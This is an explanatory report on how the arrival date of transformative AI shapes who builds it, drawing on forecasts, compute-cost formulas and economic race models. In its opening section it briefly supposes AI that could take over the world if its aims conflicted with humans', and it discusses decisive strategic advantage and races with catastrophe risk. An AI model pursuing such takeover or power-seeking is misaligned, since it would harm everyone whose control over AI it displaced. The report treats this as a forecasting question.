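# How the arrival date of advanced AI affects who builds it

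## What the question asks and who the candidates are

Artificial intelligence may one day change the economy, or the balance of power between states, on the scale of an industrial revolution. Researchers call such AI transformative AI. Its arrival date is the year it first exists, though many writers speak of "timelines" instead. The date determines how long governments and companies have to prepare, and it also affects who builds the technology. The organisation best placed to build transformative AI next year may not be the best placed in twenty years, because companies rise and fail, states change their policies, and countries learn to make chips they used to import.

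*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares three cases. If AI systems can do all AI research by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build transformative AI. If that point comes in 2035, transformative AI will probably still be built in the United States, but China has a substantial chance, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading American companies. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to be in front.

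Each of these judgements describes what to expect if advanced AI arrives by a given date, not how likely that date is. Forethought presents the note as rough work in which it has limited confidence. The three years are still convenient reference points, so in this report early, middle and late arrival mean arrival by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045 respectively.

### What counts as arrival

There is no agreed test for transformative AI. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares its arrival to hikers climbing through a cloud. The mist thickens gradually, so they can't say exactly when they entered it, but they later agree that they are above it. Ord's own threshold is AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with those of humans, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Forethought's three cases date a narrower milestone,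 the full automation of AI research and development.

Forecasters need a more precise threshold. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney report a 2025 workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated whether the US government would lead the first project to reach AIR-10, an AI system that makes leading research teams' progress on AI algorithms ten times faster. They describe a test that could identify such a system. Some research teams, chosen at random, work for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022, and the others work for one week with the candidate system. Judges who do not know which team is which then compare the quality of the output. Only work on algorithms and new model designs counts, so a system that only helped engineers design better chips would not pass. Perhaps nobody will run the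 test, in which case a panel of experts would have to decide whether a system qualifies.

Who builds advanced AI can depend on which threshold is used. Several workshop participants thought the US government might care more about later milestones than about AIR-10, perhaps ones close to superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). A company could then build the first AIR-10 and a government the first superintelligence, so forecasters using different thresholds could name different builders and both be right.

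A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training sets a model's internal parameters and uses large amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. A developer's lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability.

A lead matters more once AI speeds up research. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress after AI systems have taken over most AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it reaches AIR-10, and the follower gets no similar help. In those six months, the leader can make as much algorithmic progress as its teams would otherwise have made in five years. Whether this progress produces better models also depends on compute and on how quickly improvements become harder to find. At the extreme, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage,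 which means enough technological superiority to dominate all rivals. This possibility is why many of the writers care so much about who gets there first.

### Building, acquiring and controlling

"Who builds it" can mean who trains the first system, who acquires it, or who controls its use. In an ordinary product launch, one company does all three, but with transformative AI, different actors may do them. A company could train the model and a government could then demand a copy, or a government could leave the model with the company and dictate how the company uses it.

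Anderson-Samways and Delaney define a US-government-led project by two conditions. The government decides whether and when development of the model starts and stops, and it acquires the finished model and is free to decide whether and how to deploy it. Officials need not choose the training data or run the computers. The government's copy need not be the only one, but merely regulating what the company does with its own copy is not enough.

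The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, meets the definition. Companies and universities did much of the work, but the government directed the effort and took possession of the weapons. An imaginary case from the workshop handout does not meet it. The White House receives a daily report on a company's training run, and the President can order the company to stop but never does. The company finishes the model and deploys it. The government has a say over training but acquires nothing. A law that forced companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model would not meet the definition either, because the government would acquire a model whose development it had not directed.

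This strict standard excludes a scenario that three of the eleven participants thought more likely than a government-led project, in which the government acquires the system once it exists and its importance has become obvious. So even if a forecast that a private company will build the first AIR-10 is correct, the government could still acquire it soon afterwards.

States can also decide who else gets to build advanced AI. The Defense Production Act, a US law on industrial production for national defence, lets the President control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a government project might use that power to take up so much of the available compute that nobody outside it could train a frontier model. AI companies would remain privately owned. Whether a president could do this in practice,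 especially without the support of Congress or the courts, is contested.

### The candidates

The leading American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, start from the strongest position in late 2026. They have the compute, staff experienced in running very large training jobs, and years of unpublished know-how. They lack the legal powers of a state, and one workshop participant also expected private contractors to have weaker cybersecurity than government laboratories. Ord thinks different companies may well lead by 2035, perhaps because a burst bubble will have ruined those that overextended themselves financially.

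Newer companies can hire people away from the leaders and bet on methods the leaders neglect. Anthropic began this way in 2021, when a group of OpenAI employees left to found it. But a newcomer has to raise the money for compute and rebuild expertise the incumbents already have, and if advanced AI arrives early, the newcomer will have almost no time for either. Its best opportunity seems to be a failure of current methods, though Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) casts doubt on how long that opportunity would last. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects the large laboratories to avoid risky new approaches as long as bigger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he thinks they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, then pick up where they left off.

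University and non-profit groups have ideas but comparatively little compute. A group that discovers an important idea will not necessarily be the one that builds advanced AI with it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it. To build transformative AI, a small group would have to find a method so efficient that large data centres no longer mattered. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, a scenario from the non-profit forecasting group AI Futures Project, one reader thought that researchers would probably discover an algorithm able to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale, which would leave small groups with little chance. Neither made a detailed case, so the exchange is better evidence of where people disagree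 than of who is right. If the first reader is right, a count of who owns the most chips is a poor guide to who will build transformative AI.

Unlike start-ups, government laboratories in the United States have a state's legal powers and potentially its budget behind them, and the Department of Energy runs substantial high-performance computing facilities. But four participants in the 2025 workshop judged these laboratories to be far behind industry in AI, in compute and especially in talent, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney record no existing effort to catch up. If advanced AI arrives soon, the government would almost certainly have to work through private companies, by contract or in a consortium. It would have time to build up the people and equipment to do the work itself only if advanced AI arrived later.

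Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, work in a country that may be able to expand industrial production faster than the United States can. Their main weakness is the supply of advanced chips. Forethought wrote in January 2026 that the United States controls the hardware supply chain, and that China's prospects for 2035 depend heavily on whether it can produce such chips at home. The candidate could also turn out to be the Chinese state rather than any one company.

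### How the date and the builder are connected

Part of the connection is causal. A later arrival gives developers that are behind more time to copy, hire and invest. Ord expects that if advanced AI arrives in 2028, the companies and technologies in place will be much the same as today, and the US president probably will be too. A 2035 arrival would allow nine years of change, and he points out that transformers did not exist nine years ago. By 2035, US export controls on chips, which began in 2022, would have given China thirteen years of incentive to develop its own industry. China might also have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Governments also need years to pass a budget, recruit staff and set up a project, so Forethought thinks government control becomes more likely the later advanced AI arrives.

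The rest of the connection is evidential rather than causal. Nobody yet knows how hard transformative AI is to build, and the arrival date will be a clue. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, current methods, or something very close to them, were probably enough, and the organisations best at those methods had the advantage. If it has still not arrived by 2040, one natural explanation is that those methods reached a limit, in which case skill in them may count for less.

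The type of intelligence explosion may also depend on the date. Forethought distinguishes three types, driven by better software, better chip designs and the production of more chips. Software can improve fastest, and AI will probably automate that work first, so an early explosion would come mostly from software and would favour whoever already had the best models and researchers. A later one is more likely to come from chip production, where factories matter more and China may have an advantage.

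If Alexander is right, the date advanced AI arrives is weaker evidence about the method used to build it than it first appears. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which the expected remaining life of a thing grows with its age. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives even odds that an equally important successor will appear within nine years, and a one-in-four chance that it will appear within three. (For a method of age *t*, the chance of a successor within *x* years is *x*/(*t* + *x*), and 3/12 is 25%.) For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches one in four after about five years. Advanced AI could therefore depend on a new method and still arrive soon. Today's leaders could also put their compute behind a new method at once, so they might still be the builders even if advanced AI arrives late. Lindy's Law is crude, but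 the argument requires only that breakthroughs come at unpredictable times.

Confusing the two connections leads to mistakes, most clearly when a delay is deliberate. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation and not a prediction, describes a scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to hold it back until 2040. Someone who knew only the later date might wrongly conclude that the technology of the 2020s had failed and that the companies specialising in it had lost their advantage. In fact, the technology was on course to succeed in 2030. The delay still has effects of its own, since rivals can use the ten years to catch up. The agreement also has effects, since the plan calls for companies in several countries to develop superintelligence slowly instead of racing in secret, as Axios' *First look* (2026)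 reports.

The same confusion can lead to mistakes in policy arguments. Forethought's middle and late cases combine what happens during the extra years with what a late date would imply about the technology, so a reader who treats the whole difference between 2027 and 2045 as the effect of an eighteen-year pause will misjudge that effect. For instance, Forethought expects slower acceleration after a late arrival, partly because whatever makes AI hard to improve would both postpone the arrival and slow later progress. A treaty would postpone the arrival without making AI harder to improve, so acceleration need not be slower unless the treaty also limits the speed of later progress.

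Who builds advanced AI can also affect when it arrives. Anderson-Samways and Delaney note that after a major national security shock the US government might outspend private industry, and a state project on that scale could bring the arrival forward. States can also delay it. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Such restrictions usually change who the candidates are. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises the concern that many forms of international restraint would concentrate development in fewer hands, and that a badly judged one could strengthen the relative position of authoritarian governments.

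## How costs decide who can reach a given capability, and when

Training an AI model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). If advanced AI follows the same path, more and more organisations will be able to afford it. But cheaper training also helps the organisations with the most money, so a late arrival doesn't necessarily favour newcomers.

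### Two effects of falling costs

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. The first, *f*ₕ, turns an investment of *i* dollars into computing operations, and depends on the price and speed of chips. The second, *f*ₐ, turns those operations into a model with performance *p*, and depends on how good the algorithms are, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). They call the relationship between dollars and performance compute efficiency. It rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the same investment buys better performance each year.

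Rising efficiency reduces the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also lets every developer, including those with the largest budgets, get higher performance from the same investment (the performance effect).

To see how the two combine, imagine a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the big spender can do it first, then the moderate spender, and eventually the individual. By then the big spender has moved on to capabilities that the other two can't afford.

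If everyone has the same algorithms and pays the same price for chips, the biggest spender reaches every new capability first, whether in 2027 or in 2045. By themselves, falling costs affect only how long smaller developers have to wait to reach the same capability.

### How long the follower waits

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves without numbers, but if growth rates are steady, the delay is easy to calculate. Suppose the leader has just reached some capability, and the follower has 1/*k* of the leader's budget. The follower's budget is then *k* times too small. Each year that budget grows by a factor *g*, and the cost of the capability falls by a factor *e* (here the growth in compute efficiency, not the mathematical constant). The shortfall therefore shrinks by a factor of *g* × *e* a year, and it is gone after *t* years, when (*g* × *e*)ᵗ = *k*. Taking logarithms,

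delay in years = ln *k* / ln(*g* × *e*).

In the formula, a follower's wait does not depend on the capability's cost. If growth rates are the same, a follower with a tenth of the leader's money waits as long for a slightly better chatbot as for transformative AI.

If *k* = 10, *g* = 2.4 and *e* = 4, the delay is about 1.0 year. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget would wait only twice as long. The value of *g* is a historical estimate of how fast training costs have risen. The value of *e* is roughly what the ImageNet example implies, since a 200-fold fall over four years is about 3.8-fold a year. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) also cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year.

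If budgets stop growing, so that *g* = 1, the delay rises to about 1.7 years, because the follower still has a tenth of the leader's money but must now close the gap through efficiency alone. Slower improvement in chips or algorithms would also lengthen the delay. This counts against the idea that a late arrival helps followers, because one of the most likely reasons for a late arrival is that progress has slowed, and the same budget ratio would then leave followers further behind in time than it does today.

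A late arrival does help the follower if the ratio between the two budgets narrows. When the budgets grow at different rates, *k* has to be the ratio at the moment the leader arrives, and *g* the follower's growth rate. For example, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes Anthropic as almost certainly having much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. With those growth rates, the leader's advantage shrinks by a quarter each year. A tenfold gap would take eight years to close, which is far too long for an arrival in 2027 but just in time for one in 2035. No company can quadruple its spending every year for eight years, but the result depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates. A follower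 that increased its spending by a third each year while the leader's stayed flat would close the gap just as fast.

The ratio can also grow. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest investors have historically raised their spending much faster than everyone else. When that happens, each year of waiting puts followers further behind.

### What the inputs are now

The figure of 2.4 comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024). They studied 41 models that had each been among the ten most compute-intensive at release, and counted the cost of each final training run as the cost of energy plus the share of the hardware's value used up. This total had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The most expensive run they studied was GPT-4's, at $40 million. Extending the trend puts the cost of a frontier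 run at $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Later estimates from the same institute are higher. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gave a rate equivalent to 2.8-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts it at 3.5-fold. A secondary source, Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, suggests slower growth. It uses Epoch AI's database and finds that the cost of the most expensive run rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, or roughly twofold a year. Poleg tracks only the single costliest run, and companies now disclose so little about their models that the record may be incomplete, but the gap is still a reason to treat the 3.5-fold estimate as uncertain.

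Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year, the compute used would grow about 5.2-fold. This is close to the fivefold yearly growth Epoch reports for frontier training runs, so the figures are consistent.

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, placed 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share a training recipe, so the difference between the small and large ones shows how much extra compute improves capability. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms and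 data. On their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. But that estimate depends on only twelve Llama models. Using each generation alone gives estimates of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, published a higher estimate in the same month. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each of several capability levels, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. On an average that gives more weight to the levels with better data, it falls about 60-fold. The essay's final estimate,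 which also draws on other research, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how fast the leading models' algorithms improve, while MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce a capability cheaply once someone has reached it. Catch-up can be faster because a follower can learn from the leader's model, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, while MIRI included them.

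The rest of the disagreement comes from sparse data. MIRI's method uses the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, so underestimating one model's compute can distort the trend. The estimated compute requirement falls almost 30,000-fold a year at one level and only twofold at another. A critic in the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, explained the high result. When the essay's author removed both, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. But the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold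 fall, compared with the author's 20-fold, and both agreed that an older threefold estimate was too low for catch-up. That estimate covered only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article giving its author's personal view, reviews all these estimates and estimates tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says much of the gain probably comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

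These disagreements affect the delay less than one might expect, because it depends on the logarithm of the growth rate. The table shows how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait, using Epoch AI's figure of 1.49 for chips throughout.

| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability | Delay if budgets grow 3.5-fold a year | Delay if budgets are flat |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (bottom of the ranges given by MIRI and Epoch AI) | 12 months | 25 months |
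| 3-fold (older estimate for pre-training) | 10 months | 18 months |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 8 months | 13 months |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 10 months |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 6 months | 8 months |

Other figures lead to similar delays. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points, and leading models have been gaining 0.55 points a year, so a tenfold compute advantage equals a lead of a little over eight months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses more cautious annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. Their product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10, so a tenfold budget gap means a delay of exactly one year.

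For the follower's delay, the catch-up rate is in principle the right one, since *e* describes how the cost changes after the leader has arrived. But distillation requires access to the leader's model. If a company built an AI researcher and used it only internally, followers would have nothing to copy, and the slower rates would be the better guide. Distillation is also of limited use for arriving first because, as Epoch AI's article notes, it makes an existing capability cheaper to reproduce without giving the copier access to a higher one.

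### When the price is beyond any company

So far, the leading developer has always been able to afford the next step. But if transformative AI requires a training run far more expensive than any company could finance, high costs would favour governments. The winner would be whoever could raise the most money, and a large state can tax and borrow on a scale that no company can match.

The delay formula also applies here, with the state as the leader. In a made-up example, the necessary run would cost $10 trillion at today's efficiency, no company can spend more than $100 billion on one run, and a determined government could spend $1 trillion. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, the government can afford the run in 1.7 years and the company in 3.3. If efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, roughly what better chips alone would provide, the government has to wait 5.7 years, until about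 2032, and the company 11.4 years, until about 2038. Slower progress therefore delays the capability and lengthens the period in which only a state could pay for it.

The argument holds only within a certain range of costs. If companies can afford the run, they don't need a state to pay for it, and if even a state can't afford it, everyone has to wait. The state must also want to spend the money while it has the advantage, which efficiency gains could quickly end.

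Some evidence suggests that companies are getting closer to the limits of what they can finance. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest AI developers plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits and possibly more than they can raise. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a June 2026 finding that capital spending by the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of the year. But the first article uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Total investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so a government would need an enormous programme to outspend the whole industry, though it could outspend any single company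 more easily.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that only a handful of governments can train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They note that two countries, the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. If the price keeps rising, those two governments are likely to benefit, while most others are in a worse position than the companies.

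A newcomer, public or private, can also face a higher price than these training costs suggest. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the $40 million they attribute to the training run, because the owner could keep using the machines afterwards. Renting avoids the upfront purchase, but a run costs about twice as much on average at cloud prices. They put the compute for a whole project, including experiments and failed attempts, at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of total costs in the four projects they examined closely.

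### What money does not buy

The formula assumes that leader and follower have the same algorithms. That assumption was more plausible when companies published their methods. Pilz and colleagues contrast GPT-2, whose architecture, data and algorithms OpenAI described in 2019, with GPT-4, for which it disclosed almost nothing in 2023. Some of the largest developers also design their own chips, which probably cost them less. If the leader's methods are three times as efficient as the follower's, a tenfold budget gap has the same effect as a thirtyfold one. With the original values of *g* and *e*, the delay rises from 1.0 to 1.5 years. If the follower's methods were instead more than ten times as efficient as the leader's, the follower would reach the capability first despite its smaller budget.

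That second possibility is the main hope of small research groups, but there is some evidence against it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team from the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A small group could have had the right idea but been unable to show that it worked. Big spenders may also gain more from an advance that everybody knows about. Epoch AI's article on software progress describes experiments that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ training operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many operations. In such cases the same discovery widens the gap between rich and poor developers, contrary to the assumption of equal improvement. However,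 these experiments are weak evidence about frontier models, which are trained with billions of times more compute.

The formula also assumes that anyone with money can buy chips, which is not quite true in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the supply of tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing three- to fourfold a year, and demand about tenfold. During a shortage, the budget ratio matters less than the ratio of chips that each developer can get, and contracts signed years ago or export controls can make that ratio much worse. Gigawatt-scale data centres also take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, which is longer than almost every delay in the table. A newcomer that receives its money on the day the leader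 succeeds, and cannot rent enough capacity, will be more than two years behind however fast algorithms improve. This handicap is decisive if advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027, whereas arrival in 2035 would leave time to build several generations of data centres first.

Finally, capability may depend on more than spending. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that training on a very large cluster is difficult engineering, so compute without experienced staff does not guarantee a good model. Data could be another bottleneck, particularly if one developer controls the best of it. Training costs also leave out the cost of running the finished model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get better results partly by using more compute for each answer. In the comparison that the MIRI essay uses as a check, the newer model took about a tenth as much compute to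 train as the older one but cost more to run, because it produced far more text per answer. A follower might therefore be able to train an AI researcher but not run as many copies of it as the leader.

Other departures from the model help followers. A developer can release an AI system's parameters, or a rival can steal them, and others can then get that capability without paying to train it. Performance may also reach a ceiling, beyond which more compute makes little practical difference. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending since then has made almost no difference. When leaders reach such a ceiling, the access effect continues and others catch up. But Pilz and colleagues note that an early leader may already have locked in its customers, and that even a small advantage can be worth a lot in direct contests such as financial trading.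 Ceilings also don't determine who reaches a capability first, because they slow the leader only after it has reached that capability.

An intelligence explosion could undermine a more basic assumption, that efficiency improves at the same rate for everyone. Pilz and colleagues touch on this in a footnote. If leaders kept their AI systems' discoveries to themselves, their efficiency would grow faster than followers', and the delay would lengthen with each new capability.

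## How race models treat a lead over time

Cost figures show when a developer can afford a capability, but not how developers react to rivals. A follower may give up, spend more or take risks, and a leader may slow down once nobody is close behind. Economists study these reactions with models of races in which the first to finish wins a prize. The models predict different effects of extra time on a lead, mainly because of different assumptions about whether rivals can see each other's progress and whether being ahead makes it easier to pull further ahead.

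### Patent races

The theory began around 1980 with models of firms competing for a patent. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, one of the earliest, a firm's chance of making the discovery in any month depends on its research spending, and past work doesn't bring it any closer, so no firm can be ahead. A firm with twice its rival's monthly chance wins two times out of three, whether the discovery takes one year or twenty.

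In later models, progress accumulates. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a paper on AI firms that share a risk of disaster, credits Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (in 1983) and Christopher Harris and John Vickers (in 1985 and 1987) with studying how firms respond when they can see their rivals' progress. A small lead can drive the other firms out of the race. Suppose two firms want a patent worth $10 billion. The leader needs ten more months of work and the follower needs eleven. Either could work faster at greater cost, but if the follower speeds up, the leader can speed up too and still finish first. The follower would pay for months of research and get nothing, so it does best to quit at once. The leader can then slow down and save money.

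This argument fails if the follower can overtake the leader before the leader reacts, which economists call leapfrogging. This can happen when progress comes in jumps or stays hidden for a while. A lead then still helps but doesn't settle the outcome, so the follower has a reason to stay in the race and the leader can't relax. Harris and Vickers found in 1987 that when progress is uncertain, the leader tends to work harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are close together.

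If a small lead is enough to drive out all rivals, the winner is decided long before anyone finishes, and is the same whether advanced AI arrives in 2027 or 2045. But if followers can leapfrog the leader, each extra year gives them another chance to get ahead.

AI development looks more like a race with leapfrogging. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals see their progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in a model of competing AI firms. In that model, a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. A company that is a few months behind can still sell access to its models, which gives it both the money and a reason to continue.

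People who fall behind in a race do not necessarily give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race turned to unsafe development when it gave them a chance to catch up. This result comes from exploratory analyses of a game, so it is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that a trailing developer might take risks in situations where the patent models predict it would quit.

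### Races to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the possibility of disaster. In its model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so a team can make up for lower capability by choosing less safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

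Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the second by *Δ*. To win, the second team would have to set its safety *Δ* below the leader's level, *s*, so its AI would succeed with probability *s* − *Δ*. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the second team, so the gamble is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to *Δ*/*e*, or keeps full safety if *Δ* is at least as large as *e*, which means it takes more risk when its lead is narrow than when it is large.

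Knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, the formulas give a 25% chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and 52% if each knows both.

In all three cases the most capable team wins. The model assigns capabilities at random before the race starts and doesn't include dates, so it can't show whether today's leader will still be the most capable in 2035. It does show that if extra years bring the top two teams closer together, whoever wins will have taken fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that races that take time could ratchet safety down, as each team cuts its own slightly in response to the others.

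In a later model, the most capable developer is the most likely to win but is not certain to. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, made each developer's chance of winning proportional to its system's performance, which grows more slowly than the compute behind it. If performance rises with the square root of compute, as in one of their examples, a developer that puts ten times as much compute into performance as its rival has a 76% chance of winning. They also found that a small subsidy to one developer can make the race less safe, whereas a very large one lets that developer both win and be careful.

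Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the race on a calendar. Gan, an economist, models three companies over what he calls the takeoff period. It starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute for making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, the chance that company *i* wins the commercial prize is

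*e*^(−*κTᵢ*) divided by the sum of *e*^(−*κT*) over all companies,

where *T* is the number of months a company takes to finish, *κ* measures how strongly the market rewards finishing early, and *e* is now the mathematical constant. Gan's value for *κ* is 0.075. A company a year ahead of two level rivals then wins with probability 55%, compared with 33% if all three are level. A six-month lead gives 44%.

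In this model, racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A shared limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 6%. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the parameter *κ* to fit an assumption that racing companies would put half their compute into research.

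The formula uses only the differences between finishing dates. If every company finishes five years later and the gaps stay the same, nobody's chances change. A later arrival of advanced AI therefore helps followers only if something narrows the gaps.

### Leads that drift and leads that grow

A simple calculation shows how luck alone could narrow it. Suppose the leader is *L* years ahead of its only rival, and each year chance events change the gap by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of *σ* years. Independent changes partly cancel out, so after *T* years their combined standard deviation is *σ*√*T*. The chance that today's leader is in front after *T* years is

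Φ(*L* / (*σ*√*T*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

This example assumes that *L* and *σ* are both half a year; neither value is measured. Today's leader has an 84% chance of being ahead if advanced AI arrives in one year, 63% if it arrives in nine years (roughly the middle case), and 59% if it arrives in nineteen (the late case). Most of the advantage disappears in the first decade. The chance of leading without interruption falls further, to 26% after nine years and 18% after nineteen, but who is first depends only on the order on the day of arrival.

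These probabilities depend on the ratio of *L* to *σ*. Doubling the lead *L* to a year, or halving the yearly luck *σ*, raises the three probabilities to 98%, 75% and 68%. Adding rivals lowers them. The leader's chance can't fall below 50% against one rival, but it would approach 20% with five evenly matched developers.

Leads may also reinforce themselves. A company with better models earns more revenue, which it uses to buy more compute. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to customers or to research, according to a company filing quoted in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Chips bought to meet demand can therefore also train the next model. AI systems can also speed up the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models, which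 speeds up the work. If the leader keeps the best model for AI research private, rivals have to use a worse one.

Copying, by contrast, tends to shrink a wide lead, because catching up is easier when there is more to copy. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. The developers train on the outputs of American models, reuse methods that American companies have proven, and benefit from leaks and theft.

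The table adds these effects to the calculation. *L* and *σ* are still half a year, and all the rates are assumed.

| What happens to the gap, apart from luck | Ahead after 1 year | After 9 years | After 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 63% | 59% |
| Copying shrinks it at a rate of 20% a year | 82% | 54% | 51% |
| Whoever is ahead pulls away at a rate of 20% a year | 86% | 74% | 74% |
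| Today's leader gains three months every year | 93% | 97% | 99% |

In the last row the answer reverses, and the leader's position is stronger in 2045 than in 2027. That requires an advantage that stays with today's leader even if it falls behind, such as cheap access to chips that nobody else can get. Revenue and AI research help go to whichever company is in front, so a rival that gets ahead early benefits from the same feedback. The third row levels off at 74% instead of rising because the first few years decide who leads and later years change little. (For a growth rate *r*, the probability is Φ((*L*/*σ*)√(2*r*/(1 − *e*^(−2*rT*)))), which approaches Φ((*L*/*σ*)√(2*r*)) as *T* grows.)

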